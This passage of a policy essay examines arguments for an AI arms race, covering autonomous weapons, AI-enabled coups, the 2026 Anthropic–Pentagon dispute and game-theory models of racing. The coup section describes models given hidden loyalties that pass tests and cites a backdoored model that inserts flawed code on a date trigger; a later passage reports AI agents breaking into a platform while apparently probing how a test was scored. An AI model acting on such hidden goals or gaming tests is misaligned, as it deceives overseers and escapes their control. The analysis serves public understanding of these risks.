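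But a government may not mind arresting innocent people. In one week of June 2017, a police data system flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in the south of Xinjiang, the region where most of China's Uyghurs live. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, according to a Chinese document that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. A powerful enough state can make a huge number of mistakes without much danger to itself if its victims are a small minority.

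The information problem is also worse for some uses of AI than for others. A camera can identify who attended a protest even if nobody gives an honest opinion, which helps explain why facial recognition works for the Chinese police while gauging public opinion is so hard. In war, satellite pictures of enemy ships do not get worse when a government censors its newspapers, but estimates of whether the enemy will fight, or whether one's own tanks have been properly maintained, depend on people who may be afraid to report bad news. More accurate missiles would not correct errors in those estimates. Farrell and colleagues think, for example, that Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine partly because he misjudged Ukrainian morale and the strength of his own army.

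A dictator's AI might therefore be good at hitting targets but bad at advising whether to start a war. This suggests that an authoritarian lead in AI would not easily bring about the world domination that proponents of the race argument fear, though rulers who misjudge their strength can still start terrible wars.

### Which governments want autonomous weapons

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies how military inventions spread, considered this question in *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016). Most discussion then concerned American drones. Horowitz warned that looking only at rich democracies could miss important trends, and he also considered autocracies and armed groups such as ISIS. In a 2018 article, he argued that nearly every kind of government has a reason to want military AI, though the reasons differ. The table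 lists these motives alongside what has happened so far.

| Who wants it | Main reason | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | Fewer dead soldiers, less burden on the public | Decades of automated air defence, heavy use of remotely piloted drones |
| Autocracies | Less reliance on people they distrust | Facial recognition has reduced police hiring in China, but no known robot force guards a ruler |
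| Rich countries with few recruits | Machines in place of scarce soldiers | South Korea developed an armed sentry robot for its border with the North |
| Armed groups | Cheap commercial technology | Many drone attacks, mostly with human pilots |

Many of the countries with too few recruits are democracies, including Australia, Canada and much of Europe. Horowitz also mentions Israel, which has money and engineers but a small population. So demand for autonomous weapons does not come mainly from dictators. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz says that about 40 armed forces have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. According to *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), both democracies and autocracies are trying to replace human fighters with machines.

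Democracies want to avoid casualties. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, and within days President Clinton announced that American forces would leave Somalia. Russia's government has faced much less pressure to avoid casualties. Britain estimated that about a million Russian soldiers had been killed or wounded in Ukraine by June 2025, but Russia kept fighting.

In a war between states, autonomous weapons could help a democracy at least as much as a dictatorship, because it could keep fighting without asking voters to accept heavy losses. A dictator who can already sacrifice soldiers freely gains less from saving their lives, but more from having an army that will not mutiny. Dictators also have more to gain from using AI at home. A police force that would fire on any crowd when ordered may be the most valuable thing AI could give them, while an elected government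 that follows the law has no use for one.

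## Would democracies with AI weapons stay democratic?

Elected leaders sometimes break the law to keep or extend their power. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces there, later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out, but that he had not done so. The lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, which lasted about six hours.

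The race argument's fifth premise is that democracies will keep both AI and their own governments under control. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt to impose martial law in 2024 failed partly because soldiers hesitated, and autonomous weapons might not have.

### Too few "fingers on the button"

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that AI weapons, which a handful of people could command, would leave too few "fingers on the button". A small plot is also easier to keep secret. Suppose that each of *n* plotters has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, independently of the others. Then

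chance that nobody reports it = 0.95ⁿ

The chance is 0.6% for a plot of 100 people, 60% for ten and 86% for three. Real plotters choose people they trust, so large plots do better than this, but each extra person still adds risk.

In the report *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. They are writing about future AI that is better than the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

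As AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, a head of state could make them obey his or her orders personally, even illegal ones. This could happen openly and gradually, with a plausible reason for each step.

A developer could instead give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests but served the developer when it mattered. If that model helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. Hubinger and colleagues made a very simple version in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Their model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training a model to serve one person in unforeseen situations would be much harder than training it to respond to a date.

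The third route is exclusive access. A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable model for themselves and set many copies to work on a takeover. Nobody else would have AI good enough to detect or resist them. This is a problem for the race argument, because AI far ahead of China's could also be far ahead of any AI available to Congress, the courts and the public. The secrecy that Aschenbrenner wants to keep AI from Chinese spies would also make it harder for outsiders to notice a plot.

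No existing AI could do all this. After a takeover, the plotters would also need people to run power stations, collect taxes and deliver food, unless AI could do those jobs too. The danger therefore grows as AI becomes able to replace more human work, and that same ability makes AI valuable in a race.

### Laws that depend on people

Many legal protections work by giving the people who carry out orders a reason to refuse. American soldiers must obey lawful orders, but a court can punish them for obeying one that is plainly illegal. In 1971 a court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 Vietnamese villagers at My Lai, although he said he had been following orders. The threat of prison can't deter an AI-controlled drone, and the engineers who programmed it may never learn what its commander ordered it to do.

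The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the army to enforce the law inside the United States unless Congress or the Constitution allows it. The penalties are fines and prison, which deter individual people, so the act works best when an illegal operation needs many people. The Insurrection Act is a large exception. It lets a president use troops at home in some emergencies, and the president has wide freedom to decide what counts as one.

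Limits on surveillance have depended on human labour too. The Fourth Amendment generally requires the police to get a judge's warrant before searching someone's home, but they can follow people in public without one. Following one person day and night takes a team of officers, so no police force could do it to everyone. Amodei points out that the government can also buy data people have shared with private companies, and that AI could use it to infer intimate details of every citizen's life. Much of this might be legal today.

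### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

In 2026 Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a supplier could impose limits that the law did not. Anthropic has its own interests in the dispute, including a reputation for safety that helps it sell Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the federal district court in San Francisco, gives a detailed account based on both sides' documents.

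American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He did not object to military work in general. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the company allowed the use of Claude for weapons development, foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

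Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Defence officials began to wonder whether they could rely on Claude in a crisis, although Amodei told them Anthropic did not object to that use.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label officials normally keep for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

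Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*, an Associated Press report in Fortune).

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, had just written a memo calling the company hostile and the risk unacceptable. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract with the message "I think we are very close here".

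### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Temporarily blocks Trump's ban and the designation under the 2010 law |
| 8 April | Washington | Refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 law during the case |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Rules that the designation under the 2010 law and most of the wider measures are illegal |
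| 25 September | Washington | Upholds the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In her August ruling, Lin found no evidence that it could, because Anthropic cannot reach a model once the department has it. By then the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

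The appeals court in Washington applied a 2018 law that is broader than the 2010 one. It covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system, not only an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Judge Gregory Katsas counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. He also found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public statements. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been worried about sabotage and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being branded a threat.

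The judges disagreed about the government's motive, but their technical findings are compatible. A company can build refusals into a model before delivery even if it cannot change the model afterwards. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to inspect like ordinary equipment. Davidson and his co-authors fear hidden loyalties for much the same reason. But that worry applies to every company's models, so removing one supplier does little to address it.

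On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear it. The court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

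On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk because its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His statement about weapons development conflicts with RedState's account of what the company allowed. Freedom Bunker also repeats a CNBC report that American forces used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed.

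### Should a company be able to say no?

The government argues that the elected president and Congress should decide which weapons the military may use, rather than Amodei, whom nobody elected. On this view, a supplier should not be able to use its terms of service to ban a weapon that Congress has not banned. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

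Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the department could call them to ask for an exception, which would be little use to an officer under missile attack. Other companies might refuse for worse reasons. A supplier with a large business in China, for example, could decline to help defend Taiwan.

However, refusing to sell something is different from commanding an army. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Lin agreed that it could. The department went much further when it tried to cut Anthropic off from companies with military contracts. Even some conservatives objected. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) criticised officials for making flimsy accusations and attacking a company on social media.

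The principle that elected authorities should decide also works only if they have decided. Congress has passed no general law on autonomous weapons or AI surveillance, so "all lawful uses" includes many things that legislators never considered. In practice, the president and his appointees then make the choice.

One company's refusal, like one soldier's, is a weak check unless others refuse too. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other technology companies to use their AI on classified systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified work off Claude within weeks.

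OpenAI's contract limits resemble the two Anthropic wanted, and it is unclear why the department accepted OpenAI's but not Anthropic's. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater", but he was writing about his main competitor hours after losing the government's business. Outsiders cannot check how the department applies the terms.

The dispute may not have hurt Anthropic overall. The company says it lost billions of dollars in business, but Harris and Cho also describe a surge in public use of Claude. In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest share listing ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

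### Safeguards, and how a government could evade them

Limits set by Congress would answer the government's objection to companies setting them. OpenAI supports legislation on the most dangerous military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Amodei made several proposals in his June essay.

Amodei wants autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, to respond to court orders and legislation as well as to commanders. A judge or legal panel could hold an off switch, or engineers could train the weapons to recognise legitimate authority. But a president who planned to ignore the courts could order engineers to remove the switch, or to build some weapons without one. Foreign hackers would also try to use the switch. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring it only in weapons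 kept in the United States.

Courts can also be too slow. Anthropic waited more than six months for the Washington court's decision, whereas Yoon's soldiers reached the National Assembly within hours. Courts are also reluctant to interfere in wartime. When the Washington judges refused to suspend the designation in April, they weighed the company's financial losses against the risk of having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A weapon designed to obey the law would also have to determine what the law was, which is hard when two courts have just read the evidence about the same dispute differently.

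Under the September ruling, a company that trained a weapon to refuse illegal orders might also become a supply chain risk, if training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation. Congress would probably have to require such training before suppliers could safely offer it.

Amodei's ban on using autonomous weapons at home would cover the police as well as the army. A government could get round it by having one operator approve targets every few seconds, since the weapons would then not count as fully autonomous. It could also claim that an emergency overrode the ban. The army would still keep the weapons for foreign wars, and flying them home might take a day. A stronger law would specify how much time and information the operator must have, and would require a separate agency to hold the weapons' ammunition or activation codes.

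A ban would still be useful before a crisis. An officer ordered to prepare such weapons for an American city would know the order was illegal, and could refuse or tell Congress.

Amodei would stop the government from buying personal data for mass analysis. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 that would have restricted such purchases, but it never became law. Even with a ban, agencies could combine tax, health and immigration records they already hold, or ask an allied government for data.

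They could also reinterpret the law in secret. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls for years, and from 2006 a secret court approved this under a law about business records. The public learned the details only when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, leaked them in 2013. An appeals court ruled the collection illegal in 2015, and Congress ended it that year. The law did eventually restrain the agency, but only because Snowden broke the rules to expose the programme. If AI did the work of the agency's analysts and contractors, fewer people would know enough to leak.

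Davidson and co-authors also propose safeguards aimed at AI developers. Independent auditors would check AI models for hidden loyalties, and several organisations would have access to the most capable models, so that no small group had sole access. The government could also buy military AI from several companies and use one company's models to check another's. But auditors may not know how to find a well-hidden loyalty, and a president could replace the auditors with friends.

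None of these safeguards would stop a government that already had an obedient robot army and was willing to ignore the courts. But they could make building such an army slower and more visible while the government still needed people who might object.

### How different are democracies?

Some critics reject the division into good democracies and bad autocracies. Kerry McInerney, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) that American talk of an AI arms race draws on old racial fears of Asia and presents the rivalry as a clash of civilisations. Others point to what the United States has done to its own citizens. In September 2011 an American drone killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born al-Qaeda propagandist, in Yemen without a trial. Another strike killed his 16-year-old son two weeks later.

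The internment of Japanese Americans is a more serious example, because elections and courts failed to prevent it. From 1942 the government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent into camps, roughly two-thirds of them American citizens. The Census Bureau helped the army work out where they lived, which a government with modern data and AI could do in minutes. Franklin Roosevelt, who had ordered the removals, won re-election in November 1944, and the Supreme Court upheld the removals the next month. Congress apologised and paid the survivors $20,000 each, but not until 1988.

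The usual reply is that an imperfect democracy is still very different from a one-party state. In its 2025 report, Freedom House, an American organisation that has received much of its money from the US government, gave the United States 84 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties, and China 9. The American score had fallen from 94 in 2010 but was still 75 points above China's.

Defying the government before a record share listing had different results in China and the United States. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later the regulators stopped the record listing of Ant, his payments company, and he disappeared from public view for almost three months. Amodei defied the US government before Anthropic's record listing. Trump and Hegseth tried to punish the company, but it sued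 them, has won one of its two cases so far, and sold its shares anyway. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed or joined briefs supporting it.

So the difference between the two countries is real. In this case it came from judges, lawyers, journalists and investors who could oppose the president without going to prison, and from officials who obeyed court orders. The restraint of American leaders had little to do with it. If AI let a president govern without those officials, a court order would have much less force. A democracy that won the race in that way could lose much of what made its victory preferable to China's.

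## Does racing make a country safer?

Racing for better AI could also leave a democracy in more danger from other countries, even if its own government behaves well. Germany put itself in more danger this way when it passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a large battle fleet, partly to make Britain treat it with more respect. Britain depended on imported food and saw the fleet as a threat to its survival, so it built battleships faster than Germany could and settled its old quarrels with France and Russia. By 1914 Germany had spent heavily on a fleet that was still too small to beat the British one, and had made Britain an enemy.

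A security dilemma arises when one state takes steps for its own safety, and other states feel less safe as a result and respond in kind. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition applies to AI, because the same model can serve for defence or attack, and states cannot count algorithms by satellite as they can missiles.

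The dilemma arises between states that mainly want to be safe, but Hitler wanted to conquer other countries, and Britain's slow rearmament in the 1930s made that easier. Racing is a poor response to a frightened rival but may be the right response to an aggressor, and governments often cannot tell which they face.

### A game with two countries

Suppose two countries each choose between restraint and racing, which here means putting speed ahead of safety in order to build the most powerful AI first. The table shows what one country gets from each combination. The payoffs match a table by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, who warn that only the order of the numbers matters. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most capable people at every kind of mental work.)

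| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 1 |

Racing gives a country a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Each government does better by racing whatever the other does, so two sensible governments end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

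Now suppose that any racing, by one country or both, has a probability *p* of causing a disaster worth −10 to each of them. A country that races alone can expect

4 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p* = 4 − 14*p*

This is less than 3 if *p* is above 1/14, or about 7%. Above that level, restraint is the best answer to restraint. But racing is still the best answer to racing, because it brings 1 − 11*p*, while holding back brings −10*p*. With a 10% chance of disaster, the payoffs are:

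| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains | 3 | −1 |
| Country races | 2.6 | −0.1 |

Each country now wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. If *t* is the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is the better choice when

*t* > (1 − *p*) ÷ 13*p*

| Chance of disaster if anyone races | How likely the rival's restraint must be |
|---|---|
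| 5% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 10% | 69% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 30% | 18% |

These numbers are only illustrative. If the disaster were worth −100 instead of −10, the threshold would fall from 7% to about 1%. The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which favours racing. If the risk were 10% when one country races and more than about 18% when both do, restraint would be the better choice even against a rival that is certain to race.

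### How competition affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice*, by the Oxford researchers Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), models how much danger competition adds when several teams try to be first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

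A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. Suppose one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

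*s* × *e* ÷ *μ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams or more enmity makes the race less safe. A higher *μ* makes it safer, because a team gains less from cutting corners when skill matters more. The next table gives the chance of disaster calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
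|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The percentages are not forecasts. Surprisingly, letting the teams know their relative positions never makes the race safer in this model, and usually makes it more dangerous, because teams that know they are almost level have the most to gain from taking risks.

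That result depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. In their preliminary draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) let luck affect who wins. The race is then often safer when teams know each other's abilities than when each knows only its own, because teams that discover they are far apart in ability compete less. They also found that a race is more dangerous if the losers' AI can cause a disaster too, since teams that are behind take more risks.

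AI companies already show some of this behaviour. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that companies sometimes held finished models back for many months, but that by 2025 outside testers usually had a few days to a few weeks. He accepts that better safety procedures explain part of the change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said in their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did. These companies were competing mainly with one another, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not remove all the pressure.

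### Would a race lead to war?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race for superintelligence also make the race disastrous. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and governments understand this. But in that case, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the Americans could finish.

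Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The United States might keep its project secret, but huge data centres and their electricity supply are hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Security good enough to stop Chinese spies from stealing the AI would protect America's lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

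The argument is strongest if governments are certain that superintelligence will be decisive. A government that sees a one in five chance of this might want to have it first, yet might not bomb a nuclear power to stop a rival from getting there first. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and decided against it.

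Matthew Rendall and two co-authors reach a similar view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They doubt that either power would go to war over an activity that looks harmless, especially while many leaders dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think governments might take similar risks if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Because AI is hard to measure, both sides might expect to win.

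Racing therefore creates a real danger of a preventive attack but does not make one inevitable. That danger is a more serious problem for Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who want a lead large enough to dictate terms, than for Hegseth, who mainly wants new models in use quickly.

### Would a race make AI harder to control?

AI would give one country a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for rivals to respond. Katzke and Futerman argue that progress at this speed is also the most dangerous for the developers. Methods that control one model may fail on a much more capable one, and engineers would have little time to invent new methods.

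Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. A test that reveals a dangerous model is also of little use if competitive pressure keeps the company from stopping. They list five dangers: AI that seizes power, people who use AI to seize power, preventive war, a series of shocks that society cannot absorb, and a gradual handover of decisions to machines. If each had an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one would be 9.6%, which is above the threshold in the game.

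There is already evidence that developers do not fully control their models. Rendall and his co-authors cite a July 2026 test in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The agents broke rules that their developers had set, though the incident was far from a catastrophe.

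Supporters of racing can reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study, and that advanced AI could do much of the safety research itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this has some merit. But they think companies in a race would use more of that AI labour to make their models stronger, and that better models would do little to help parliaments pass laws or rivals negotiate. Nobody has measured the net effect, so the value of *p* is unknown.

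Even a government that takes the danger seriously may decide to race. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. Because this government thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, it would choose to build.

They think both countries can avoid this choice by holding back together. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. In the game above, that threshold is 69% when the chance of disaster is 10%. Their optimism about cooperation therefore depends heavily on how much worse they assume racing is than restraint.

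### Could the country that starts a race lose it?

Rendall and his co-authors also warn that China might overtake the United States and win the race. If America's example persuaded Beijing to make superintelligence a national priority, the United States would face a more determined competitor than it does now. America's seven-month lead offers little protection, because copying, theft and rented chips reduce it.

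A country could also take all the risks of a race, win narrowly and still be unable to impose its will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country with AI at an imagined level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29.

Governments that want to go faster often start by removing rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that this trades lasting protection for a brief advantage. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, though even a small percentage gap can mean a lead of several months.

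Abiri also argues that well-designed rules often help innovation. Much of his evidence comes from environmental regulation, which may not be a good guide to AI. But some safety measures take little time anyway. Even if a three-week test delayed everything else, it would use up only about a tenth of a seven-month lead.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject an all-out race in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect rivals to sabotage any country that tries to dominate the world with AI, first through covert action and cyberattacks and then, if those fail, by attacking data centres. If every major power knows this, none has much to gain from trying. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

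Such sabotage has happened before. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges used to enrich uranium. The attack delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it.

The main objection is that a country may not see its rival's breakthrough coming. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable signal to retaliate, while AI progress has no such clear line. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says deterrence needs a red line that the other side can monitor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that monitoring AI progress is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. The decisive step might be a new algorithm running in a data centre that looks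 unchanged from outside.

False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a rival is close to a breakthrough, and that intelligence agencies notice 90% of real cases but also raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. About 85% of their alarms would then be false, and acting on a false one could start a needless war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no great power would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent superiority. They argue that states would threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to make the threats predictable. That is a fair point about motives, but predictable threats still require reliable information. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the arrangement would last. Better algorithms and chips will eventually make the largest data centres unnecessary, and if AI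 makes the remaining ones very hard to hack, countries will be able to threaten them only with missiles.

### What if only one side holds back?

The strongest reply to these arguments is that a country that holds back may face a rival that races anyway. In the bottom left of the game's first table, the country that races alone gets 4 and its restrained rival gets nothing. The United States faced this possibility with the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the government not to rush to build one, partly to set an example. Truman overruled them in January 1950.

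Soviet physicists were already working on the hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design it, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on. In this case at least, restraint by one side would probably not have led the other to hold back.

The United States might still have been safe if it had delayed building a hydrogen bomb. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that it could have waited, because it already had many more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union and could have detected a Soviet hydrogen bomb test and then built its own.

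Holding back is therefore most dangerous if the rival's lead would be immediately decisive and hard to detect. Supporters and critics of racing disagree about whether superintelligence would give a country that kind of lead. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the country that is behind, waiting would be much less dangerous.

### Two races against misjudged rivals

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered that uranium atoms can split. Physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. Their fear was reasonable, because Germany had excellent physicists. It also gained uranium mines when it occupied Czechoslovakia and, when it occupied Norway, the world's main source of heavy water, which some reactors need.

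But in 1942 German officials decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and gave the physicists only enough money for a small reactor project. The American project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no large bomb programme, and in November an American team found documents in Strasbourg that confirmed it. The last German reactor experiment, in a cave at Haigerloch, never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

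Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos when he learned that there was no German bomb. The others finished the weapon after Germany had surrendered, and the United States used it on Japan. Soviet spies copied the design, so the race against Germany also helped the Soviet Union.

The scientists did take one safety question seriously. Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and colleagues calculated that it almost certainly would not. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Even though Compton believed he was racing Hitler, his limit was far stricter than the 7% in the game.

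The second mistaken race began after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In early 1960 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union might have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles ready by mid-1961, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the danger of a "missile gap". After satellite photographs showed far fewer, the estimate fell in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 launchers. The real number was about four, while the United States had several dozen.

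The gap had been in America's favour all along, but the United States kept building, and had 1,054 intercontinental missiles by 1967. The Soviet Union expanded its own force and overtook that number within a few years. Soviet leaders had motives besides the American build-up, including their humiliation over Cuba.

Governments also underestimate rivals. The CIA expected the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. These cases suggest that good intelligence can be worth more than speed, and that a large weapons programme can continue after the reason for starting it has gone. They do not prove that fears of a rival are usually exaggerated.

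### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks uncertainty about rivals is the main danger. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the riskiest period is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what others can do or how they will react. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that moving quickly and fairly openly would shorten the dangerous period before AGI.

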